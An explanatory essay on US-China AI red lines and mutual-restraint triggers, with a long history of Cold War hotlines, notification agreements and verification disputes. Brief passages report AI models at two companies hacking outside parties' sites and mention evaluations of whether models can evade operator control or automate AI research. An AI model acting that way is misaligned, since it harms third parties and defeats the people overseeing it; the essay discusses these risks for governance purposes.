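# AI Red Lines Between Rival States: Defining and Invoking a Trigger for Mutual Restraint

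## What is a red line, and what would one for AI do?

In international politics, a red line is a stated limit with a known response to anyone who crosses it. Governments have drawn such lines mostly around weapons and territory. Scientists and campaigners have argued for several years that artificial intelligence (AI) needs them too, and in 2026 the idea entered diplomacy between the United States and China. The most ambitious proposals concern whether the two rivals could agree in advance on a point in AI development or use at which both would hold back, and on how either could declare that it had been reached.

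"Red line" is a loose term. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), an interview study of 25 researchers, defines it as a limit whose crossing should "trigger a big response" from developers or governments. This definition leaves open who responds and against whom. People use the term for a threat, an agreement to stop together, and a flat ban, and they often confuse all three with a hotline.

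### Threats, triggers, prohibitions and hotlines

A threat has the form "if you do X, I will do Y". *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, treats such a threat as a kind of coercive diplomacy, in which one state names an action and warns another that punishment may follow. President Obama warned Syria in this way against using chemical weapons in its civil war, and the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a literal red line on a chart at the United Nations to mark how far Iran could go in enriching uranium. Some threats deter by defending the present state of affairs, and these can stand for years. Others compel a change, usually by a deadline, as when Turkey told Syria in 1998 to expel the Kurdish group PKK. It is easier to tell when a compellent threat has worked, because the target visibly complies, whereas a state that never crosses a deterrent line may never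 have wanted to.

The political scientists Altman and Miller use the term in the same sense for nuclear proliferation, where a red line is a level of capability beyond which a state risks punishment. The nearest equivalent in AI is a threat to sabotage a rival's most advanced projects. Deterrent threats may also violate international law. The UN Charter forbids threats of military force, and Robinson and colleagues point out that the International Court of Justice has left open whether the ban covers deterrent threats.

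A mutual-restraint trigger has the form "if X happens, we both stop". It is an agreed condition that, once somebody declares it met, obliges both sides to stop or slow a named activity. It targets neither side, so both governments are bound whichever country X happens in, even if it happens in a private company's data centre and that company's government did not want it.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, came close to proposing a trigger in September 2026. Its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from AI that would require steps to slow development. The phrase came from a post in which the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV said such threats should be kept separate from ordinary technological competition. A shared definition would set the condition for a trigger, but the think tank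 left the size and kind of slowdown for later talks.

A country could hold back on its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how it could make that commitment credible, and suggests that an agreement between several countries might make stronger mechanisms available. The politics also favour an agreement. "We can't pause", Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that September, because "the Chinese won't pause". That is an objection to stopping alone, and a trigger is meant to meet it by making each side's stop depend on the other's. Whether this could work is a much harder question.

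A standing prohibition bans something permanently and unconditionally. Most public campaigning about AI red lines uses the term in this sense. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" and sorts them into limits on how people use AI and limits on how AI systems behave. A ban on mass surveillance in public spaces is an example of the first kind. A rule that a system must refuse to help anyone with a biological weapon is an example of the second, and the developer has to build that limit into the system.

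The best-known campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with the backing of more than 200 prominent people. It asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, describes the Call as seeking categorical prohibitions. But the Call's text also includes holding developers to "shared thresholds", which is closer to the language of triggers.

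*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that where those jurisdictions prohibit anything about general-purpose AI, they mostly prohibit certain uses, while the international debate is largely about what a system can do. The difference matters considerably between two rivals, because a state can honour a ban on a use and still build a model capable of it, in case it later changes its mind.

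A prohibition can become a trigger if someone specifies the response to a violation. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reported that scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing in March 2024 and called for limits on AI development. Their statement included the line "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". As it stands, this is a ban, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden on developers to show that their systems will not break it. To turn it into a trigger, two governments would have to agree on what each must do if a system improved itself without approval.

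A "red line" is easy to confuse with a "red telephone", or hotline, which carries messages but sets no limits. Both phrases recall the Cold War, though the link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried text, not calls. Two governments can have an excellent hotline without agreeing on what either should do when a message arrives. The Center for American Progress separates the two ideas, proposing an "AI red phone" and, as a different measure, a definition of a genuine threat. Other accounts combine them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who imagines a "crisis management mechanism" through which the governments would also "define red lines".

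The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is a hotline in this sense. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) observes that it would not restrain either country's AI work and has no enforcement or verification.

### What an AI line would be about

Every proposal uses several technical terms. An AI model is a program that developers train rather than write. During training, computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a rule written for "frontier models" covers different systems each year.

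Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with a trillion weights trained on twenty trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute appeals to treaty designers because it is a single number and using a lot of it takes large buildings full of chips. But it is only a measurable proxy for the danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a cap on training compute as the working example of a treaty limit and concedes that models would keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms.

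A capability evaluation is a closer measure of the danger. Evaluators give a model a task, tools and a time limit, then score the result to judge whether the model has reached a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests testing, for example, whether a model can discover novel pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator's control. AI companies already use such thresholds. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), their safety frameworks name capabilities that should trigger measures such as a pause in deployment or tighter security.

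Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It can result from misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. Governments may understand this term differently. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many different definitions of it in China.

The last of these ideas is AI that automates AI research. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a broad definition, systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. A stricter definition requires a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. The fear is that AI could build better AI, which could then build better AI again, faster than people can follow. Twenty of the 25 researchers counted this among the most severe and urgent risks, and many thought it made all the others worse.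 They disagreed on whether red lines would help. One complained that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. Another said that a line drawn too early blocks useful work and one drawn too late is useless. The sample was small and far from random (182 people received invitations), and the interviews date from August and September 2025. Within a year, a leading developer had said that automation of this kind was already under way.

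In 2026 this became a matter for heads of government. In April the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding holes in cyber-defences that the company held it back from the public. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) described elites in both Washington and Beijing as unnerved, and put the two countries' combined share of the world's frontier computing power at 90%. In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside parties' sites. Both paused training on new models, then largely resumed it with stronger safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts at pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. The two companies endorsed the letter, which did not specify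 a mechanism. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that by mid-September worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' coming meeting.

### The six parts of a trigger

An invented case shows what an agreement would have to contain. Two rival states, Arden and Boral, both fear AI that automates AI research. They agree to halt large training runs if any model in either country, working unaided, can start with a small existing model and produce a clearly better one in two weeks with a fixed supply of chips.

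| Part of the trigger | What Arden and Boral agree |
|---|---|
| The thing measured | Whether a model can improve the small model by a set margin, with no human help |
| The threshold | Success in at least 5 of 10 attempts |
| The observer | Each state's own testing institute, with one inspector from the other state in the room |
| Who may invoke it | Either head of government, by written notice |
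| The response | Within three days, both states halt every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The exit condition | The halt ends after six months unless both states renew it |

One spring, Boral's institute tests a Boral company's new model, which succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts. Boral's president sends the notice. Arden, whose own companies have produced nothing comparable, must stop its large training runs too.

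Each line of the table reflects an unstated decision. For the task, the two states chose a two-week exercise as a proxy for runaway research, which is their actual concern. A model could excel at the exercise but be mediocre at real research, or the reverse.

A model can meet or miss the threshold by chance. Suppose both states are worried about a model that succeeds at least half the time, and they set the threshold at 5 successes in 10 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 40% will still reach the threshold in about 37% of test series, which would be a false alarm. A model with a true rate of 60% will fall short in about 17% of them, which would be a missed crossing. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50 successes, both error rates drop below 3%, but the test takes ten times as much computing.

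An observer sees only the models that somebody submits for testing. Seventeen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, contrasts AI with nuclear arms control in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), arguing that missiles and warheads have signatures a rival can detect and count, whereas it is far harder to establish everything a given algorithm can do.

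Invocation is the formal declaration that a red line has been crossed. It is a separate step from observing the crossing, and whoever has the power to take it has their own interests. If Boral had been well ahead and wanted to stay ahead, its president might not have acted on the institute's report. Arden can also send a notice, but a state that is behind has a reason to send one on weak evidence. If the agreement required both states to sign the declaration, either could block the halt.

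The response has to specify an activity to restrict, and it need not measure the same thing as the condition. Arden and Boral watch for a capability and then restrict compute. Training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP continue, and so does the use of every model already trained, including the one that met the condition. A stricter response would also shut that model down, which would cost the company that owns it more and probably meet more resistance from the company's government.

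Finke divides exit conditions into those that relax a restriction, for example by raising a compute cap in steps, and those that end the agreement permanently. None of the treaties he surveys, which range from nuclear and biological weapons to the ozone layer, sets specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They deal mainly with a state that wants to leave early. The six-month limit in the invented agreement is easy to verify, but it does not depend on whether the danger has passed. Companies that expect the halt to lapse can also spend the six months preparing larger training runs to start when it ends.

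## What did Washington and Moscow set up to communicate in a crisis?

Between 1963 and 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed five agreements that dealt with parts of the problem Arden and Boral's agreement addresses, though they never signed one like it. The five covered how to reach each other in a crisis, which events each side had to report, and what each side then owed the other.

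The first of the five followed slow communication during the 1962 crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 26 October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a 3,000-word offer to settle the crisis. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, an online history of the cipher machines involved, Washington needed about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret the message. A harsher letter arrived the next morning, when the Americans had barely prepared an answer to the first. Kennedy replied to the first letter and acted as though the second had never come. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, the Harvard scholar Steven Miller (2020) describes Kennedy's team making decisions based on speculation about Moscow's intentions.

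The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022) credits the strategist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, editor of the magazine *Parade*, among others, with proposing a direct link before the Cuban missile crisis. The United States proposed one to the Soviet Union in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two signed a memorandum on 20 June. Miller dates the start of service to 30 August. Crypto Museum gives 13 July, but it also reproduces a press caption that dates the arrival of a Soviet teleprinter at the Pentagon to 26 August, so the later date is more likely.

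### The 1963 link

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) provided for a terminal in each capital with teleprinters, machines that type out text sent over a wire. The main circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier let the technicians coordinate and served as a backup. The link needed one because the cable could be cut, as happened once when a Finnish farmer hit it with a bulldozer.

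Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. The Soviet Union supplied four sets of Russian-language equipment for Washington, and the United States supplied four English-language sets for Moscow. The Americans first sent the sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet. The Soviet operators replied with a poetic description of the Moscow sunset.

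The two governments also had to encrypt the traffic without showing each other how they protected their own secrets. They used a Norwegian machine that combined each message with a tape of random characters, and the receiver held a duplicate tape. Operators used each tape only once, which makes the cipher unbreakable if the characters are truly random. Each government made the tapes for the messages it sent, so it did not have to rely on the other's random characters to protect them. Its embassy delivered the duplicates to the terminal in the other capital.

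The link carried text partly because engineers in the 1960s could hardly encrypt speech reliably without giving away secret technology. Crypto Museum considers language the more important reason. A written message gives leaders time to have it translated properly and think about their answer, whereas they have to react at once to speech heard through an interpreter. The governments kept to text when they added satellite circuits in the 1970s and fax machines in the 1980s, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2024) describes the present link as a secure form of email.

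Operators tested both original circuits every day. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), a secret paper since declassified, reported that the crews in Washington and Moscow were working together hourly and had built a professional rapport. The main American terminal was in the Pentagon, with others at the White House and at a reserve command centre inside Raven Rock Mountain in Pennsylvania.

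The memorandum placed very few political duties on either government. Each had to keep its own end of the link running and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Neither had to send a message or answer one. In its December 1962 proposal, the United States had said that it seemed neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which a leader might use the link. A trigger needs such a list, and the two governments began to write one eight years later.

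### Duties to notify and consult

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) reproduces what diplomats usually call the Accidents Measures Agreement. It ties particular events to particular duties:

- If an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and could create a risk of nuclear war, the two states must notify each other immediately. The state that owns the weapon must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it.
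- If a state's missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, it must notify the other immediately, again if the event could create a risk of war.
- If a state plans a missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction, it must say so in advance.

The two governments were to send urgent messages mainly over the hotline. The agreement left the government that observed an event to judge whether it "could create a risk" of war, and therefore whether the duty applied.

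In 1976 the two governments added a protocol that shortened the time needed to send a warning. They agreed on six short messages, each a code word and a number, and each capital held the full text in advance. The protocol took effect in March 1977. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* says it may have stayed entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013.

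| Message | What the sender reports | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | A nuclear weapon may have detonated through an accident or an unauthorised or unexplained act | Send relevant information as it sees fit |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Urgently send what information it has |
| ATOM 333 | Someone or something is interfering with warning systems or their communications | Urgently send what information it has |
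| ATOM 444 | The sender's own missile, carrying no nuclear weapon, has gone astray and may alarm the receiver | Send relevant information as it sees fit |
| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wants the receiver to explain its actions | Urgently send what information it has |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the receiver may misread the sender's actions | Send relevant information as it sees fit |

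The Pentagon paper estimated that operators could send Moscow a two- or three-sentence message within five minutes, and that translating an incoming government message had taken about ten. A code made translation unnecessary and gave each government a fixed way to declare that a listed event had happened, which is most of what invoking a trigger requires. The declaration led to an exchange of information and carried a general duty to act in the spirit of the 1971 agreement, but no code obliged either government to stand forces down.

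American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft routinely shadowed each other, sometimes close enough to collide. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1970. Smith says in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs ran the talks as a practical matter and kept them away from political attention.

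The resulting Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 applied to commanders in their routine work. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area* (2016) lists a duty to signal operations and intentions with agreed codes. A summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists adds that each side generally had to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchanged information about incidents through the naval attachés in their capitals, and delegations met every year to review how the agreement was working. In a 1973 protocol, both sides promised not to make simulated attacks on each other's nonmilitary ships.

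The closest precedent for a mutual-restraint trigger is the *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1973), published in the United Nations Treaty Series. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Washington on 22 June 1973, a year after the naval agreement. Article IV applies when relations between the two states, or between either of them and another country, "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict". It also applies when a dispute between other countries appears to risk drawing either the United States or the Soviet Union into nuclear war. In either case, both governments "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations with each other" and make every effort to avert the risk.

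This has the form of a trigger but lacks most of the other parts. Relations between two countries cannot be measured like a test score, and the article does not say to whom they must "appear" dangerous. The text provides no way to settle a disagreement between Washington and Moscow over whether the condition has been met. Consultation is the only specific act it requires. Article VI then exempts the right of self-defence and each side's obligations to its allies, which together covered most of the reasons either side would have had for moving its forces.

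The last of the five agreements created offices to handle messages. In 1983 a group led by the senators Sam Nunn and John Warner (who had signed the naval agreement as secretary of the navy) proposed centres that would keep a 24-hour watch for nuclear incidents and help to manage crises. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe how the plan was scaled back. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration, but according to CIA reports from the talks, the US delegation suggested various roles for the centres and the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters.

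The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Federation of American Scientists, 1987) required each government to run a centre in its capital and use it to send the notifications that other agreements called for. The American centre was in the State Department and the Soviet one was in the Ministry of Defence. According to the official account published with the text, the centres were not meant for crisis management. Their first big task came from a May 1988 agreement on missile launches. It required each state to give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area before firing any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

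### Three crises

Nobody used the hotline in the weeks before the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The first substantive message, from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, arrived at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June, a few hours after the fighting began, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* for that day. The White House had no terminal, so Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the Pentagon's line patched through.

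The two leaders exchanged twenty messages during the war, and the early ones were cooperative. Johnson replied in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, welcoming the Soviet message and promising to use American influence to end the fighting. The Americans also used the link to explain the movements of their fleet in the Mediterranean, which Moscow might otherwise have misread.

Messages on the hotline still took time to arrive and be translated. According to records in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, Soviet operators transmitted one of Kosygin's messages at 9:48 a.m. on 8 June, and the American terminal logged its receipt at 10:15. A translator had read it through by 10:28, and the president had it at 10:31, 43 minutes after transmission. That was much faster than in 1962, but the official translation wasn't ready until 12:35 p.m., nearly three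 hours after the message was sent.

The tone changed on 10 June, when Kosygin complained that Johnson's assurances did not match what Israeli forces were doing, as they were still advancing in Syria. He warned that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the superpowers might face "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded in part by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased that day, at least partly because Israel had finished taking the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline had made things worse at one critical moment.

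Historians also disagree about the purpose of the Soviet messages. In *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, Simon and Simon describe a traditional view that Soviet leaders were trying to prevent escalation, as the link's designers had intended. A revisionist school holds that Moscow had helped cause the war, which makes its appeals for calm harder to accept as sincere. The transcripts alone cannot settle this, because a sincere warning and a bluff would read much the same.

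Washington and Moscow first had real occasion to use the 1973 agreement four months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and by 24 October Israeli forces had encircled an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. In a letter sent through the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to enforce the ceasefire together, and wrote that if Washington refused, Moscow would have to consider acting alone. That night Henry Kissinger and other senior officials, meeting without Nixon, raised American forces, including nuclear forces, to DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels, and expected Moscow to notice.

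Washington put its nuclear forces on alert hours before it answered Brezhnev's letter. The reply, sent in Nixon's name, said that unilateral Soviet action would violate Article II of the June agreement, in which both states had promised to refrain from the threat or use of force where it might endanger peace. Moscow sent no troops, and the crisis passed. The duty to consult under Article IV did not visibly slow either government down, though a defender of the agreement could call the exchange of letters the urgent consultation that the article required.

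In 1983 the danger was that one side might be frightened without the other realising. On 26 September the Soviet early warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report wrong and did not escalate it. The report closely matched the event that ATOM 222 described, yet no public record shows Moscow asking Washington for an explanation. This may be because Petrov had called it a false alarm, so his superiors had no apparent attack to ask about.

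That November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet forces raised their readiness, including air units in East Germany and Poland. Analysts and historians have disagreed ever since about how frightened Soviet leaders were. A 1984 American intelligence estimate described the Soviet reaction as elaborate but concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. A longer official review in 1990 took the fear much more seriously. Some historians, including Simon Miles, have since argued that the near-war is largely a myth and that Soviet intelligence understood it was watching an exercise.

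The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) reports that the State Department removed 15 pages on the exercise from its official history. The Archive republished them with other records, and says these show that Soviet military leaders genuinely feared a first strike. It cites a warning by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots of the US Air Force that the exercise could have led to "a potentially disastrous situation". The Archive fought in court for the release of this material, so it is not neutral, but the documents make it hard to maintain that nobody in Moscow was afraid. They are weaker evidence about the political leaders, who would have had to order an attack. None of the agreements then in force between the two governments required NATO to announce a headquarters exercise of this kind. Washington and Moscow later agreed to give each other advance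 notice of major strategic exercises, and sent those notices through the new centres.

### Routine traffic and rare messages

The centres have carried far more messages than the hotline. They exchanged 1,800 in their first year and eventually more than 25,000 under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that staff test the line with human contact every two hours. Their figures for 2017 to 2022 show 12,892 New START notifications and only 76 service and miscellaneous messages, the category that would presumably include any unplanned message.

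One of the rare unplanned messages came on 11 September 2001. After the attacks on New York and Washington, American forces went to DEFCON 3, as they had in 1973, but this time the US government wanted Moscow to know that it was not the target. The military link in the Pentagon was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the centre that included the sentence "This is not directed at Russia".

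An incident in 1995 shows how a notice can fail after someone has sent it. Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the crews watching the radar screens, and President Boris Yeltsin spent several minutes considering whether to activate the "nuclear briefcase" used to order a strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that the risk reduction centre would have got the notice to the right people. That seems plausible, since the Russian centre belongs to the Ministry of Defence. They are more cautious about the larger claim that the centres have prevented war, and concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. (Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, and has an obvious stake in the question.)

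The two countries have also kept up their launch notices as relations have worsened. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, but both sides pledged to keep sending the notices. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) still ranks them among the most important tools for reducing nuclear risk. They place little burden on the sender, because a state that gives a day's notice can still launch its missile as planned.

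Leaders have continued to use the hotline in crises, to apply pressure as well as to reassure. Kissinger recalled sending a message over it during the 1971 India-Pakistan war to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow, and President Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Most of the limits on what forces could do came from the least ambitious agreement, the one between the navies. It set rules for how captains should behave near each other and gave their superiors a yearly meeting to raise complaints. The 1973 agreement was much more ambitious, but the published record contains no clear case in which it restrained either government. Kissinger, who had helped negotiate it, wondered whether it had been worth the effort. Wikipedia's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* quotes him as calling the result only "marginally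 useful".

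## How did Cold War governments decide that a line had been crossed?

Hotlines and launch notices work when a government wants to inform its rival. A government that has crossed a line usually wants to hide it, so its rival has to detect what happened and then prove it. Between 1962 and 1990 Washington accused Moscow of putting forbidden weapons in Cuba, exploding nuclear devices underground that were larger than allowed, and building a radar where a treaty prohibited one. The charges about Cuba and the radar were true. The charge about the explosions, which American officials repeated for most of a decade, was probably false.

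### "Offensive" weapons in Cuba

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships were unloading weapons in Cuba, and Republican senators alleged that these included nuclear missiles. The question for the government, according to a memorandum quoted by the U.S. Department of State, was "where and how we should draw the line". On 4 September, Kennedy and a dozen officials worked out a public answer in a meeting preserved in the Miller Center's recording, *Drafting Meeting on the Cuba Press Statement* (1962).

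Kennedy's *Statement on Cuba*, reproduced by Teaching American History, listed what American intelligence had found: antiaircraft missiles, torpedo boats carrying missiles with a 15-mile range, and about 3,500 Soviet technicians in Cuba or on their way. Kennedy said it had not found Soviet combat units, Soviet bases, "offensive ground-to-ground missiles" or any other "significant offensive capability". He warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if that changed, but did not say what the United States would do.

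Kennedy and the Soviet government used the word "offensive" differently. Kennedy classified weapons by type, counting ground-to-ground missiles as offensive and anti-aircraft missiles as defensive, while Moscow classified them by purpose. On 11 September the Soviet government declared that the arms it was sending were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes". In October its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured Kennedy (1962) that Soviet training of Cubans was "by no means offensive". Soviet officials could have argued that missiles meant to deter an American invasion were defensive too. But the September declaration had also denied any need to look for missile sites outside the Soviet Union, and the missiles in Cuba contradicted that denial under either definition.

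Kennedy had defined the line by hardware, so aerial photographs could show whether anyone had crossed it. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba. A Soviet medium-range missile is about twice as long as an antiaircraft missile, and its trailers and launch site look different from the air. Analysts identified medium-range missiles in the photographs the next day, and Kennedy saw the evidence on 16 October. Six days later Kennedy (1962) announced the discovery on television, quoted the Soviet assurances and called them false. He also said that the Soviets had defied his public warnings of 4 and 13 September by deploying the missiles.

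The definition of an offensive weapon was less clear in borderline cases. After Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the American and Soviet governments argued for about three more weeks over whether Soviet light bombers in Cuba also counted.

The warnings had come too late to prevent this. Khrushchev had approved the deployment in the spring. The first ship carrying medium-range missiles was already at sea on 4 September and reached Cuba within days. Kennedy told the television audience that an operation of this size must have been "planned for some months". Khrushchev would have had to reverse a large secret operation halfway through to respect the line.

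Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, who attended the drafting meeting, later said that Kennedy had drawn the line at a point he thought the Soviets had not reached and would not reach. The line was meant partly to calm opinion at home and seemed to carry little risk. U.S. officials then took more than five weeks to discover that he was wrong, partly because fear of losing an aircraft had led them to keep U-2 spy planes largely away from the interior of Cuba.

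### A limit of 150 kilotons

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the yield of underground nuclear weapon tests. Yield is the energy a test releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), and photographs cannot show it. From 31 March 1976, the treaty banned tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Each side was to monitor the other using "national technical means", a state's own tools for observing from outside the other's territory, such as satellites and seismometers. The phrase let both governments rely on spy satellites without mentioning them. Both also promised not to interfere with the other's equipment, and to consult and answer inquiries when doubts arose.

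The yield limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was a political choice. The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations finished the text in about three weeks and had it printed on treaty paper with a blank space for the threshold. The Soviet weapons ministries had wanted a sliding scale that would allow one or two tests a year above a megaton and a few more at 500 kilotons. His delegation thought a sliding scale would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

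An American official later told Timerbaev that the US military had asked for 600 kilotons, that Kissinger and Gromyko had settled on 200, and that Nixon then proposed 150 at the summit. Brezhnev accepted. Gromyko kept insisting on 200 until Premier Kosygin told him to sit down and listen. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that Nixon instead opened at 100 kilotons, and that Kissinger raised the figure overnight because the secretary of defense would accept nothing below 150. They think Washington liked the final figure mainly because it hardly disturbed the American weapons programme. Seismologists expected to be able to monitor any of these levels.

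The negotiators knew that designers cannot predict a yield exactly. A side understanding, which officials called the "whoops" clause, excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and reach distant stations first. Seismologists measure the height of the wave and the time it takes to complete one cycle. They divide the height by the time, take the logarithm, and add a correction for distance. Averaging the results from many stations gives the body-wave magnitude, written mb. Each extra unit of magnitude means a wave ten times as high.

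After measuring an explosion's seismic magnitude, analysts need a formula to convert it into yield. They get one by plotting magnitude against yield for past explosions whose yields they know. The United States had data from its own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara, but very few announced yields for Soviet tests.

This mattered because the rock under the two countries' main test sites differs. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, explains that Nevada lies above unusually hot rock, which absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan stands on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly, so a bomb tested there produces a stronger seismic signal than the same bomb tested in Nevada.

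Seismologists worked out good formulas for both sites after the Cold War, once they knew more of the yields. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives these, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: mb = 3.87 + 0.86 log₁₀ Y
- Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.77 log₁₀ Y

If the Soviet Union exploded exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, the logarithm of the yield would be 2.176 and the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.77 × 2.176, or 6.126. An American analyst using the Nevada formula would subtract 3.87 from that magnitude and divide by 0.86 to get 2.623, the logarithm of 420. A test that complied with the treaty would therefore appear to have a yield of 420 kilotons, almost three times the limit.

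The remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. With these two formulas, the right amount at 150 kilotons is about 0.38. The next table shows the results for the same legal test using corrections that people proposed or used.

| Correction subtracted | Corrected magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula, to the nearest 5 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.126 | 420 |
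| 0.20 | 5.926 | 245 |
| 0.35 | 5.776 | 165 |
| 0.45 | 5.676 | 125 |

The calculation is slightly less exact than it looks, because the formulas were fitted to tests below 150 kilotons and the Nevada formula has to be extrapolated to reach 420. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), published during the dispute, gives a different formula for large Nevada explosions. That formula converts the uncorrected magnitude to about 510 kilotons, which would have made the false violation look even worse.

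### "Likely" violations

American scientists had had evidence of this problem since 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device under an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Even so, when the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims.

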